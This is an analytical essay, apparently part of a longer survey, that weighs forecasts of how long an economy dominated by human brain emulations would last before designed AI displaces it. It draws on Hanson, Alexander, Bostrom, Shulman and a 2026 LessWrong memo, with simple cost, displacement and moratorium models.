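The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects useful knowledge to reach AI builders even earlier, before the first em. In his article for The Conversation, he writes that researchers already know some of the brain's basic methods, such as reinforcement learning and hierarchical information processing, and that a few more principles might be enough for programmers to build neuromorphic AI. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he adds that a push towards emulation might produce neuromorphic AI without ever producing a true emulation. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes the two technologies as coupled, because people who try to build emulations may end up with neuromorphic AI.

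Progress in brain emulation and designed AI is likely to be coupled because AI builders can use incomplete results about the brain. An AI builder who learns one rule by which the cortex stores information can try it in a program right away and use ordinary machine learning for everything else. An emulation team needs every part of the brain model, including slow processes such as the changes in gene activity that alter a cell over hours or days, and some parts are much harder to measure than others. Laboratories would therefore probably spend years able to copy useful parts of a brain but not a person, and during those years their work would benefit AI builders most.

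Emulation teams might also end up building neuromorphic AI. Where they couldn't measure a mechanism, they could train a substitute until the whole system performed well. But many substitutes would perform well without working the way the original brain does. The finished mind might be very capable but a poor copy of the person, especially in how it learned and changed over time.

How much AI would gain from this depends on what limits its progress. If AI builders lack an idea, studying the brain may give them one, but a better map of the cortex will help less if they mainly lack computing power.

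If early findings were enough to produce designed AI, it would arrive before the first em, and there would be no em era. For designed AI to follow ems by hours or months, the missing knowledge has to come from work researchers can do only with a working em.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, suggests in *Book Review* (2016), his review of *The Age of Em*, that ems would speed up brain science. The field is slow, he writes, because opening someone's brain to experiment on it is dangerous, and governments forbid most such experiments. Ems would remove both obstacles. Researchers could run controlled trials on thousands of copies of the same mind and reload any that died. They could also read the exact state of every simulated cell at every moment, which they can't do with living tissue.

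Hanson answers, as in his ladder argument, that a brain is like someone else's tangled code, and that studying it would not even double the relative pace of AI research. His view that engineers can copy a mind without knowing how it works supports this answer, because a successful copy then wouldn't prove that anyone understood the mind.

The comparison with code works better for reading a brain than for experimenting on one. A programmer who can run a tangled program a million times, changing one line each time, will learn a lot that isn't obvious from reading the code. But learning that a part is essential doesn't by itself show how to build a better one. Hanson doesn't base his limit of two on any measurement, and Bostrom doesn't say how much knowledge would spill over.

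Without better evidence of how much experiments on ems would speed up AI research, we can calculate the speedup a short era would require. Hanson's main case has ten doublings at one a month, or ten months in total. If the experiments made AI research ten times faster relative to everything else, the era would last one month. Shortening it to ten hours would take a speedup of about 730 times. An era of a few months is therefore easy to defend on these grounds, but an era of hours would require the first working ems to reveal nearly everything that AI builders were missing.

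### Editing ems

Alexander worries most about what employers would do to ems. Hanson allows for small changes to em minds, and suggests that a competitive economy might suppress sexual desire. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can do this today, and expects employers to start "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em".

Stimulants would follow. Drugs such as Adderall help people concentrate, but they can be addictive and bad for the body. An em has no body to damage, and engineers could simulate the drug's effect only in the brain regions where it helps and restore a saved copy if something went wrong. Alexander thinks employers would then have no reason to leave any worker without stimulants.

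Next, employers could take control of the brain's reward centres and make a worker enjoy the task in hand and nothing else. Combined with the stimulants, this would produce workers who never thought, or wanted to think, about anything but their work. Most people might refuse to live like this, but employers would need only the few who agreed, since those few could be copied as often as employers liked.

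Editing ems would also be profitable. One commenter on Hanson's response to the review imagines an edited em that does the same job with 10% less computing power. Its copies could take over an entire industry, paying the inventors 5% of their wages as a licence fee until someone made a better em.

Alexander sees almost no interesting difference between this world of edited ems and an "Ascended Economy", an idea he draws from the writer Nick Land. In that economy, companies run by algorithms lend to and build things for one another and keep growing, with no people involved. The ems would look vaguely human from outside, but he doubts that this would matter.

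Competition could change the population of ems even if nobody edited them. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that it would favour groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. One of his 2008 posts shows why employers might want such workers. He imagines millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all expert in one programming language. A new language appears, copies of Bob learn it, and the Alices can no longer pay for the hardware they run on. Ordinary people facing deletion would look for allies and fight. Shulman concludes that the owners would probably lose their property unless they had a reliable way to make ems accept deletion without resisting.

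In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replies that many habits that look like distractions are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities that a focused one misses. People who attend only to their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and follow office politics. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships. Evolution kept these traits because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects engineers to repair and reuse them before they try to replace them.

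Hanson offers the example of Alexander, who has a demanding job as a psychiatrist and still finds time to write long essays. Hanson doubts that drugs to suppress sex and stray thoughts would make Alexander much more productive, and says an em economy would want many copies of him "pretty much just as he is".

The point about breaks is weak because, as Alexander explains in his review, an employer could let an em sleep once, save it, and start every shift from the rested copy. No similar shortcut exists for noticing an unexpected problem or earning a colleague's trust. Hanson's reply is therefore more convincing for managers and researchers than for ems that do one narrow task for an hour and then end. He limits it to the early part of the era and says he can't offer long-term assurances.

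Neither of them says how long it would take to go from suppressing an emulation's sex drive to producing a mind with nothing human left. Alexander's ten minutes is a joke about the first and easiest edit. The emulation researcher Anders Sandberg takes up Alexander's point in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* and warns that the age "may not last long in real-time" before something far more radical replaces it, but he gives no figure either.

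Even a fast version of this change might not shorten the em era as economists would measure it, because a drugged and single-minded em is still a copy of a particular person's brain and still earns wages. Designed AI might even take longer to displace edited ems, which would be cheaper and more productive than the originals. Alexander's argument is better read as a forecast of how soon ems would stop living lives we would recognise. But if engineers went on to take minds apart and rebuild them from pieces, the era would also be over by Hanson's 1994 definition.

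### How hard minds are to understand

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book in the same month as Alexander, says Hanson's scenario is vulnerable to both designed AI and the editing of ems because of similar assumptions. Hanson assumes human-level intelligence is hard to understand because it needs complex systems, so ems would live through many subjective centuries before anyone built AI from scratch. For similar reasons, he assumes engineers would take a long time to redesign ems into something very different. McCluskey considers these the most uncertain assumptions in the scenario.

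Hanson allows for moderate improvements, which McCluskey puts at no more than a doubling of IQ before further gains become hard to find. Hanson argues that improvements of this size would have only small effects on the rest of his analysis. McCluskey finds his reasons somewhat plausible but expects them to convince few sceptics. He suggests the assumptions could also fail if engineers emulated a bonobo, adjusted the settings that affect its intelligence, and ended up with something smarter than a human. This would require brains to be only slightly easier to adjust than Hanson supposes.

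Designed AI could still arrive within months even if minds are as hard to understand as Hanson thinks, because his centuries are measured in the time ems experience. At 1,000 times human speed, ems would live through five centuries in six calendar months. If designed AI arrived ten hours after the first ems started work, they would have had only about fourteen months of their own time to invent it.

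## The view that emulations would keep their place for a long time

Hanson has also argued that ems could keep many jobs long after designed AI began to overtake them. He made this argument in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, dated 9 July 2019 in *Our Future*, a collection of his posts on Arjun Panickssery's website. Three years earlier, he had estimated that the era would last a year or two. In the 2019 argument, ems last because designed AI never beats them at everything. An era could also last because somebody holds designed AI back, which would depend more on politics than on economics.

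### Why old technologies survive

New technologies sometimes replace old ones almost completely. Asphalt roads carry far more traffic than gravel ones, and most buildings in rich, hot places now have air-conditioning instead of fans and very thick walls. But many old technologies survive. People still walk despite having cars and trains, and they still build with wood as well as steel.

Hanson explains the difference by comparing a new technology's average advantage with how much that advantage varies from one use to another. Steel may be better than wood on average, but its advantage varies widely between bridges, floors and chairs, so wood keeps some uses. Variety within each technology has the same effect. As an extreme case, Hanson imagines a contest between all technologies whose names start with A and all those whose names start with G. Both sets are so varied that neither could drive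 out the other.

Hanson expects computers to displace minds gradually, because mental tasks vary enormously, people differ widely in what they do well, and computer systems differ even more. Hardware is the one advantage that could outweigh this variety, since chips keep improving and brain cells don't, which helps computers at nearly every task. Ems would remove that advantage, because human minds would then run on the same chips as other software.

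He even expects ems to win back many jobs that humans had lost to computers. If a program does some bookkeeping for a fifth of what a human charges, an em that does it for a tenth would take the job back. But that em couldn't displace a program that costs a thousandth of the human wage. The number of jobs ems win back therefore depends on how cheap designed AI already is when ems arrive.

Hanson doesn't put numbers on his rule, but a simple model can. Let m be designed AI's average cost advantage over ems, on a logarithmic scale, and let s be the standard deviation of that advantage across tasks. If the advantages follow a bell curve and each task goes to whichever worker is cheaper, then:

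em share of mental work = Φ(−m ÷ s)

Here Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below z. When m is zero, ems and designed AI are equally good on average and ems do half the work. The ems' share falls to 10% when m reaches 1.28 times s. The table gives the number of economic doublings this fall would take, using invented values for the spread between tasks and the speed at which designed AI gains on ems.

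| Designed AI's gain on ems per doubling | Doublings if s is a factor of 2 | Doublings if s is a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| 20% | 4.9 | 16 |
| 3% | 30 | 100 |

Variety prolongs the era, as Hanson argues, but how fast designed AI gains on ems matters just as much. Even with a tenfold spread, ems would lose most of their remaining work within about four doublings if designed AI doubled its relative advantage each time. They would keep more than a tenth of the work for a hundred doublings only if designed AI gained on them by less than 3% per doubling.

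Some of Hanson's examples also make old technology look more competitive than it is. Walking survives partly because people already have legs, but an em runs only while someone pays for its hardware, and the owner could use that hardware for designed AI instead. Walking also accounts for a small share of the distance people travel. Ems could likewise survive in many niches without doing most of the paid mental work.

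### Brain software and written software

The claim that designed AI would gain slowly rests on a theory Hanson published in January 2019 in *How Does Brain Code Differ?* He treats the brain's contents as a kind of code and asks where it would beat the code that programmers write, once both could run on the same cheap hardware.

Programmers who need something new usually write new code and keep its links to existing code few and simple. This modularity means that a change in one place forces few changes elsewhere. But programmers put only limited effort into organising the whole program. As they adapt it to new conditions, it becomes fragile, or "rots", and eventually someone rewrites it from scratch.

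Evolution never separated software from hardware, so it couldn't start new code in a blank file, as a programmer can. New abilities had to fit into a brain that took up scarce space and energy. Evolution could make room by enlarging the brain, deleting something old, or representing what was already there more compactly. Hanson argues that, over a very long time, this pressure produced code that is less modular than a programmer's but much better integrated and built on better abstractions. He sees little sign of rot in the brain's evolved learning systems, although what a person learns over a lifetime does slowly become less flexible.

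If he is right, designed AI would take over small, self-contained and fast-changing tasks, while ems kept work that requires considering many things together. In his summary, "brains will manage big pictures, while artificial code manages details." Ems would also be hard to replace in tasks that involve constant coordination with other ems, because each kind of code works most easily with code of the same kind.

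This theory fits hand-written programs much better than it fits today's AI. Hanson noted that people generate "a few parts" of artificial code by statistical analysis of large datasets, but developers now build the leading AI systems this way, by training them on data. A trained neural network is densely connected, and nobody can easily split it into parts that work alone. Training also puts a network under something like the pressure that Hanson describes in evolution, because a network of limited size has to represent far more data than it could store word for word. Designed AI may therefore be acquiring the integration that was supposed to be the ems' advantage.

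Hanson allows that artificial code might eventually become as well integrated as a brain, but he suggests that the descendants of brain code might also have improved by then. This is hard to reconcile with his description of brain code as a tangled package that is difficult to understand or modify. Designed AI should improve faster than code that engineers can't easily change. Even if they can change brain code easily, the improved minds may soon stop being copies of anyone.

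A commenter on Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* (2017) expected engineers to go beyond drugs and small edits and delete whole abilities from ems, such as speech from one that only sorted satellite photographs. Hanson's later theory partly answers this, because parts are hard to delete when they all depend on one another.

In the 2017 post, Hanson tried to find out why so many people expect human-like software to lose. He polled his Twitter followers and found that most expected entirely new categories of software to appear and win. In a contest only between brain-like software and the kinds people already write, just a quarter expected brain-like software to lose badly. He concluded that people had no specific reason to bet against human-like minds and simply expected a lot of change. But whether ems lose to a familiar kind of software or a new one makes no difference to how long the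 em era lasts.

### An era that fades

The year-or-two forecast has the era end when some new kind of growth begins. In the 2019 argument, the ems' share of the work shrinks over many doublings, so any end date depends on how large a share counts as dominance.

The two forecasts can be reconciled. In Hanson's ladder argument, designed AI reaches human level about ten doublings after ems arrive. If "human level" means as good as ems on average, then m is zero at that point and ems still do half the work. With a tenfold spread between tasks and gains of 20 to 100% per doubling, their share would take another 4 to 16 doublings to fall to a tenth. On these assumptions, the whole era would last 14 to 26 doublings. At the monthly rate Hanson projects, that is a little over one to two years, including 4 to 16 months of gradual decline.

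In *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, Hanson says that brain code may have a long future, at least when measured in economic doublings rather than calendar years. If the economy doubled every month, a hundred doublings would take just over eight years and multiply output by about 10³⁰. But the Sun gives off only about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, a difference of 44 doublings, so growth would almost certainly have to slow down before reaching a hundred. An em era of a hundred doublings could therefore last a very long time, but mostly because growth had slowed.

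An abstract of *The Age of Em*'s chapter on change, *Variations*, describes a slow shift of this kind. As the era goes on, software that runs many calculations at once becomes more efficient relative to emulation, and ems respond by using more software tools. They work with better and better programs, much as office workers do now, and the account does not require a sudden takeover by those programs.

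*The Age of Em* depends heavily on designed AI being slow to arrive, which *AGI Timelines* (2016) calls one of its most important assumptions. Hanson's 2019 argument still works if designed AI is well advanced when ems arrive, as long as that AI is much better at some tasks than at others. This is why he became much more confident. In the book he expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 5% of future situations, or at least 30% if his key assumptions held. In 2019 he gave the book an 80% chance of being a useful guide, and offered to bet on it at even odds.

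The jump from 5% to 80% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the 5% was a minimum and the 80% was a best estimate. The 5% was also a share of future situations, while the 80% was the chance of passing a single test. Hanson had made that test easier to pass by counting the book as relevant even if ems earned only a tenth of world income.

The bet's terms reveal little about how long the era would last. Hanson would win if ems held the agreed share of world income for any "period" within the agreed number of doublings and his book described that world usefully. Suppose the two sides settled on 12 doublings and a 10% share. At one doubling a month, ems would have a year to reach that share. Hanson could still win if they held it for only a week before designed AI displaced them. Somebody would also have to judge whether the book's description was useful. Hanson was still presenting the scenario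 in 2026, at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico.

### One system for nearly every task

Hanson allows an exception to his argument. Technologies that take over a field, such as asphalt and air-conditioning, tend to come from one or a few key innovations and to have something simple in common. He agrees that if one research team found a few insights that let it build a system better than everything else at almost all mental work, that system could displace ems quickly. He calls this scenario "pretty crazy", though not impossible, because progress in computer science has come in modest steps, like progress in most other fields.

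But he has combined the claim that a single team would make a sudden leap with the claim that a single kind of system would do nearly everything. Either could be true without the other. Since 2019, AI has gone a long way towards a single kind of system that does nearly everything, without a sudden leap by a single team. Several competing companies have built language models on similar principles, and the same model can write essays, translate, answer legal questions and program computers.

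Only the generality of the AI systems affects how long the em era lasts. In the model above, a general system reduces s, because improving the underlying AI model helps with many tasks at once. It probably also speeds up the growth of m. Both effects shorten the decline. A hundred rival companies selling similar general systems would displace ems as thoroughly as one company would.

A general system may still be excellent at one task and unreliable at another that looks just as easy to a person, and ems could keep the second kind of work for a while. But Hanson inferred from the range of designs in use that designed AI would stay varied. That inference is much weaker when one design spreads across most tasks, which also weakens the argument from economic competition for a long em era.

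### Holding designed AI back

People could also keep an em era going by choice. In the simplest case, a single group leads in emulation and decides not to build designed AI, or not to let anyone else build it. If the group has rivals, it can delay designed AI only while its lead lasts. In his 2008 debate with Shulman, Hanson thought the leading firm was unlikely to be much more than a year ahead. To delay longer, the leader would have to control its rivals, as in Shulman's scenario of ems who extend one state's power over the whole planet.

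Otherwise rivals would have to agree. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by the researcher djbinder on the forum LessWrong, offers a way to calculate what such an agreement might achieve. The memo assumes that human-level designed AI comes first and that governments then impose a moratorium on developing it further, which emulation researchers would use to catch up. The question is how much it would help if money spent today let them finish slightly sooner.

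Suppose the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and ems take T months to build. The chance that it survives that long is about e^(−hT), where e is roughly 2.718. Finishing Δ months sooner makes a difference only if the moratorium would have lasted until the earlier date but not the later one. For a small Δ, the chance of this is:

V ≈ h × Δ × e^(−hT)

If h is very low, the moratorium would almost certainly have lasted anyway. If h is very high, it would have collapsed long before the ems were ready. The gain is largest in between, when h = 1/T and the moratorium's expected length equals the time ems take to build:

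V = Δ ÷ (eT)

The memo uses 12 months for T and 0.3 months for Δ. The second figure is what djbinder expects from $100 million of early spending, because a capable AI would soon redo most of the work paid for in advance. The maximum gain is therefore 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. At a 1% monthly chance of collapse the gain is 0.27%, and at 50% it is 0.04%. The memo's final estimate is 0.3%.

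djbinder also thinks this kind of world is unlikely. The memo gives a 10% chance that ems would be useful in principle, meaning that copies of trusted people would make the world safer in a way nothing cheaper could. If so, it gives another 10% chance that world politics would allow a moratorium. Together these make 1%. The memo calls the whole calculation deliberately very stylised, and both tens are guesses.

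The same model can estimate how long an em era would last under a moratorium. When the chance of collapse is constant, a moratorium that has already survived a year is no safer than a new one. At a monthly chance of h = 1/12, the moratorium has a 37% chance of lasting until ems arrive. If it does, the em era would last about a year on average, roughly what Hanson forecast for quite different reasons. For an average of ten years, the monthly chance of collapse would have to fall to about 0.8%, and for a century to less than 0.1%.

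Assuming a constant monthly risk may overstate how long an agreement would last among fast ems. Alliances break down when leaders change, interests shift and old threats fade, and these changes could happen at em speed. If ems ran at 1,000 times human speed, an agreement that typically lasted a hundred years in their experience would last about five weeks by the calendar.

### What an agreement would need

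The parties to an agreement would have to gain more by keeping it than by cheating. Suppose a cheater who builds designed AI in secret gains G, a cheater who is caught loses L, and inspectors catch a cheater with probability p. Cheating doesn't pay if:

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheats to deter cheating. If the gain is ten times the penalty, they have to catch more than about 91%. Building designed AI could bring control of most of the economy, so the gain might be enormous. The others would also have to act before the cheater became too powerful to punish.

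An agreement not to build designed AI is harder to keep when there are more parties. If a hundred groups could each build designed AI, and each had a 0.1% chance of breaking the agreement in any month, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10% a month. The agreement would last about ten months on average.

Inspectors would have to see what computers were running, because ems and designed AI would use the same hardware. Counting computers might work if large data centres were banned altogether, but if ems were legal, a building full of them could look exactly like a building full of illegal AI. The shared hardware that protects ems from designed AI in Hanson's economic argument would also help people hide designed AI from inspectors.

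The agreement would also have to cover research on ems, since partial results would help AI builders. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* estimates that the research does harm when anywhere from 5 to 95% of the problems have been solved. A moratorium that funded emulation research while forbidding designed AI would therefore help people build the AI it forbade, unless it also kept the results secret.

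If designed AI already existed, stopping research wouldn't be enough either, because employers would go on using the AI they had, which djbinder estimates would be far cheaper than an em. For ems to do most paid mental work, the agreement would have to forbid employers to use existing AI. Ems who lived on their wages would have a strong reason to support that ban, but it would raise every employer's costs, so the owners of firms would have a strong reason to evade it.

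Hanson thinks that futures without competition are harder to arrange than many people imagine. While speculating in 2021 about what could explain UFO reports, he described one in which an alien world government had lasted for millions of years by limiting new technology and forbidding most settlement of other stars, since distant colonies could escape its rules. It might control any colonies it did allow through strong surveillance, local political officers and the threat of destruction from a distance. But Hanson suggests that such a government might ban brain emulations along with advanced AI, in which case there would be no era of emulations to prolong.

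## The view that designed AI comes first and there is no emulation era

The forecasts of hours, of a year or two and of a long decline all start with a working em in a world where humans still do most of the mental work. But designed AI may take over that work before ems exist. If it already does the work more cheaply when the first em runs, employers have no reason to hire ems, and there is no em era. Ems might still be useful to researchers, or give some people a way to outlive their bodies, but they would never dominate the economy.

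Ems will do most paid mental work only if they cost less than both humans and designed AI. Cheaper chips help them compete with humans, whose wages don't fall with the price of computing, but help much less against designed AI, which runs on the same chips. If the price of computing halves, an em that cost a hundred times as much as designed AI still costs a hundred times as much. The gap closes only if em software improves faster than AI software.

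For there to be no emulation era, designed AI must arrive first, and ems must be too expensive to catch up when they arrive.

### How far emulation has got

Researchers have built whole-brain models of a worm, a young zebrafish and a fruit fly. None is fully accurate, according to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (October 2025). The worm, *C. elegans*, has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Its digital versions can crawl but do little else, and they often behave incorrectly. BAAIWorm, the most advanced of them in 2026, cannot learn because its connection strengths are fixed, and it doesn't copy any individual worm.

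Work on flies gives better evidence for the method. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled more than 127,000 fly neurons, and the model's results matched what biologists knew about the circuits for feeding and grooming.

Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece of rodent brain imaged in enough detail to map its wiring is about one cubic millimetre, or roughly 0.2% of a mouse's brain. Schons puts the cost of mapping at more than $1,000 per mouse neuron, or over $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. At $1,000 per neuron, a human brain with 86 billion neurons would cost $86 trillion, so mapping has to become thousands of times cheaper before anyone can afford to map one. Much of the present cost comes from paying people to correct errors made by the software that traces neurons, and AI is already reducing that cost.

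Researchers also need recordings of living neurons, which so far cover about 80% of a young zebrafish's neurons, 2% of a mouse's and almost none of a human's. Schons thinks good recordings of a whole mouse brain may not come until late this century, if they come at all.

He is more hopeful about emulation itself. In his article for Asimov Press, he estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation could cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one could follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both dates assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He allows for costs ten times higher and for delays of ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 years for the human, which would push the human date as late as the 2090s. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median date for the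 technology as 2064 and adds that researchers tend to expect designed AI first.

Even a successful emulation in the late 2040s might not be able to hold a job. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron passes on a signal, which takes milliseconds. They know much less about how its connections change over hours and days as an animal learns. The best microscopes can examine a synapse only in dead tissue, so nobody can watch the same one change over a week. An emulation built without that knowledge might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories, so it would be nearly useless to an employer, though still useful to neuroscientists.

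### Emulation after human-level AI

If AI reached human level first, it might finish developing brain emulation quickly. The 2026 memo that modelled a moratorium on AI also estimates how long this would take, assuming that very capable AI makes the thinking and software almost free and leaves mainly the laboratory work.

Researchers would first have to find the rules by which neurons learn. The memo's estimate for this step is three to twelve months, because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Scanning a mouse, running the emulation and checking its behaviour would take two to four months, and the human scan would take another two to four. Done in sequence, these steps would take 7 to 20 months. According to the memo, about six months is the very optimistic case, and the work could easily take more than a year.

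The human scan limits how much further intelligence can shorten the schedule. Technicians would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks, each a cubic millimetre, and soak them in a gel that swells in water, expanding the tissue enough for its synapses to be visible under an ordinary light microscope. Scanning each block would take four or five days. Finishing in a year would need about 16,000 microscopes, and finishing in three months would need four times as many. If the scan missed a molecule that turned out to matter, the team would have to start again with another brain, because scanning destroys the first.

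AI that could plan all the science in this short schedule could probably do most office jobs too, so the quickest route to ems leads to an economy with little need for them. Less capable AI would leave more jobs open but would help less with the research.

Ems might still be able to compete for a while even if designed AI comes first. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander estimates how long AI will take to get from one milestone to another. At the first, it can do nine in ten knowledge-work jobs. At the second, it clearly outthinks even the greatest human geniuses in nine fields out of ten. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than a year, 50% that it is less than four years and 75% that it is less than ten. If ems arrived 18 months after the first milestone, AI would probably not have reached the second yet. Whether ems could compete with it would then depend on what an em cost.

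### The price of one emulation

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. A simple program would update each one 10,000 times a second, which takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second in a fairly detailed model. Almost all of that work is wasted, because a typical cortical neuron fires only one to five times a second. A better program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, and works out in one step how it has changed since the last update. Combined with less precise arithmetic, this reduces the requirement to about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, according to the memo. Some 5,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that data centres use for AI, could handle that.

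Memory is harder to save. An idle synapse needs no calculation, but the computer still has to store its strength, its recent history and its connections, because a signal could arrive at any moment. The memo estimates that this takes about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

3,500,000 ÷ 80 ≈ 44,000 chips

An em needs about eight times as many chips to hold its synapses as to do its calculations. The memo rounds the number of chips needed to 40,000 and treats this as the pessimistic case. If engineers could delete many of the weakest synapses without harming the mind, the number would fall to about 20,000, or 10,000 at best, though nobody has tested this on a realistic brain model. At $2 per chip per hour, running one em would cost between $20,000 and $80,000 an hour.

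According to the memo, an em on such hardware would run at one to five times human speed. At the memo's central price of $40,000 an hour, each hour of human-equivalent work would cost $8,000 to $40,000. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. On these figures, an em would be too expensive to displace a well-paid human, let alone designed AI.

The comparison with designed AI is far worse for ems. The 20,000 chips that run one em could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, or perhaps 200 copies if models become much larger. The gap per task is even bigger, because a language model writes much faster than a person. At the prices the memo uses, a model can write 2,000 words for at most nine cents. An em that took four hours would cost $160,000, nearly two million times as much. The model's cost is somewhat understated, since many models now reason at length before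 they answer. But even if the model used a hundred times as much text, the em would cost about 18,000 times as much.

The variety between tasks that Hanson points to wouldn't keep ems competitive across a cost gap this large. Even if relative costs follow a bell curve with a tenfold spread between tasks, ems that cost 200 times as much as designed AI on average would do about 1% of the work, and at 2,000 times as much they would do about 0.05%. To keep even a tenth of the work, they could cost no more than about 19 times as much on average.

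The supply of chips would also limit the number of ems. The memo puts the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2026 at the equivalent of about 40 million H100s, enough for 2,000 ems. A billion ems would need half a million times as much hardware. The forecast behind the memo's figure has the stock growing two and a half times in 2027. If it somehow kept growing at that rate, it would be large enough for a billion ems after about 14 years, before Schons's date for the first human emulation. The chip shortage might therefore be over by then, but chip owners could still earn more by running designed AI.

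### Making an em smaller

Distillation could greatly reduce the cost of an em. Engineers would run the full emulation, record what it does, and train a much smaller neural network to do the same. The memo cites a central estimate that a computer could match the brain's useful work with about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 600 times fewer than the memo's detailed model needs. If memory shrank by the same factor, 20,000 chips would become about 33, and an hour of em time would cost about $67. At that price, an em would be much cheaper than a senior professional but would still cost thousands of times as much as designed AI to write the 2,000 words.

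How well this would work depends on what the smaller network can learn from. If engineers can train it on the activity inside each brain region, they get an enormous amount of data from a short run. If they can use only what the emulation says and does, they get very little and may have to run it for a long time. Copying someone's next few seconds of behaviour is probably manageable. Copying how that person's beliefs and memories would change over several years is much harder, because the full emulation might have to live through those years first. That would be slow and expensive, and it raises the moral problem of making a person live for years to produce training data.

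A distilled em may not count as an em. Sandberg and Bostrom's test classes a network trained only on a person's behaviour as a simulation rather than an emulation, so its success could count as another success for designed AI.

### What happened to Hanson's premise

In 2016 Hanson assumed that AI would be less than halfway to human level when ems arrived. Alexander challenged this premise at the time in *Book Review*, pointing out that Hanson expected ems in about a century but acknowledged surveys in which AI researchers generally expected human-level AI in less than 50 years. Taken at face value, those dates put designed AI first by about 50 years. Hanson set the surveys aside in favour of an informal survey of his own.

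Alexander complained that Hanson hadn't treated emulation with the same suspicion. According to Alexander, Hanson relied on a few articles by enthusiastic futurists and didn't ask any neuroscientists when brain scanning would be ready. Alexander also objected to Hanson's claim that extra research funding brings much less than a proportional increase in progress. The study Hanson cited was about government-funded crop research, which is very different from private investment in AI.

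He added an argument from history that he thought Hanson might have made. Engineers usually build a machine that does a job before they understand how living things do it. Cars don't have artificial muscles, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. This is only an analogy, but it has held up well for AI. Language models learned to write from huge amounts of text, while biologists still can't make a convincing simulation of a worm.

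At the pace Hanson's respondents reported, AI would have covered 8.5 to 17% of the distance to human level between 1992 and 2026. It has clearly gone much further. AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem and proved many other open conjectures, as Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) reports in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?* The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Tabarrok (2026) in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, no longer expects anyone to need him to prove a theorem. AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, though researchers are still finding out how well they do on less standard ones.

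Office work is closer to what ems were supposed to do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) thinks about ten people with AI could now do most of what 35 people did when he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers. That would replace about 70% of a highly educated staff. Many of his friends and former colleagues disagreed when he first made a similar claim, and he distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from deciding what it should work on next. But the claim would hardly be arguable if the field were still less than halfway to human-level AI.

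The premise looks stronger if progress is measured by money earned. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, written in 2019, Hanson observed that human brains earned more than half of the world's income, far more than was spent on computer hardware and software. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) still used a similar measure in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He argued that if AI were as capable as human knowledge workers, companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on it. The laboratories' revenue was about 10,000 times too small. Although revenue is a good measure of who dominates the economy today, it is a poor guide to how much research remains, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology.

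Abilities matter more for Hanson's ladder argument. In that argument, the em era lasts one doubling of the economy for every 15 years of AI research, at today's pace, that remain when ems arrive. The era would therefore last ten doublings only if designed AI were still 150 years away when ems arrived. If ems came five years before designed AI, the era would last a third of a doubling, or about ten days in an economy that doubled monthly, and if they came after it, there would be no era.

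### When designed AI might arrive

Patel changed his mind in November 2026, largely because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Later that month, in a debate Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil has long predicted later dates than most forecasters. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* includes in its reading list an earlier episode with him titled "AGI is still 30 years away".

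The two men differ by a decade, but both expect designed AI before Schons expects the first human emulation. The order is less certain than it looks from the medians, since both technologies could arrive very late. In a rough calculation, emulation comes first about 14% of the time. This uses normal distributions centered on Erdil's 2040 for designed AI and Sandberg's 2064 for emulation, with invented standard deviations of 10 and 20 years. The 14% probably overstates the chance of an emulation era, because the first emulation would be far too expensive to employ.

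Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even if AI begins to improve itself. Alexander expects something similar for a different reason. In his median forecast, AI surpasses the top geniuses before firms have finished adopting AI of ordinary human ability. Humans might therefore still hold many paid jobs when the first em runs, but the em would have to compete for those jobs with AI as well as with humans. It would have the best chance where clients want a particular person, such as a lawyer they already trust, but there aren't enough jobs of that kind to support an era of emulations.

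### Hanson's recent case

In a 2023 talk at a Foresight Institute workshop, *What if Cheap Emulations?*, Hanson still suggested that the age of em could begin in the next century, after a transition of less than a decade. He was giving talks on his book as late as 2026.

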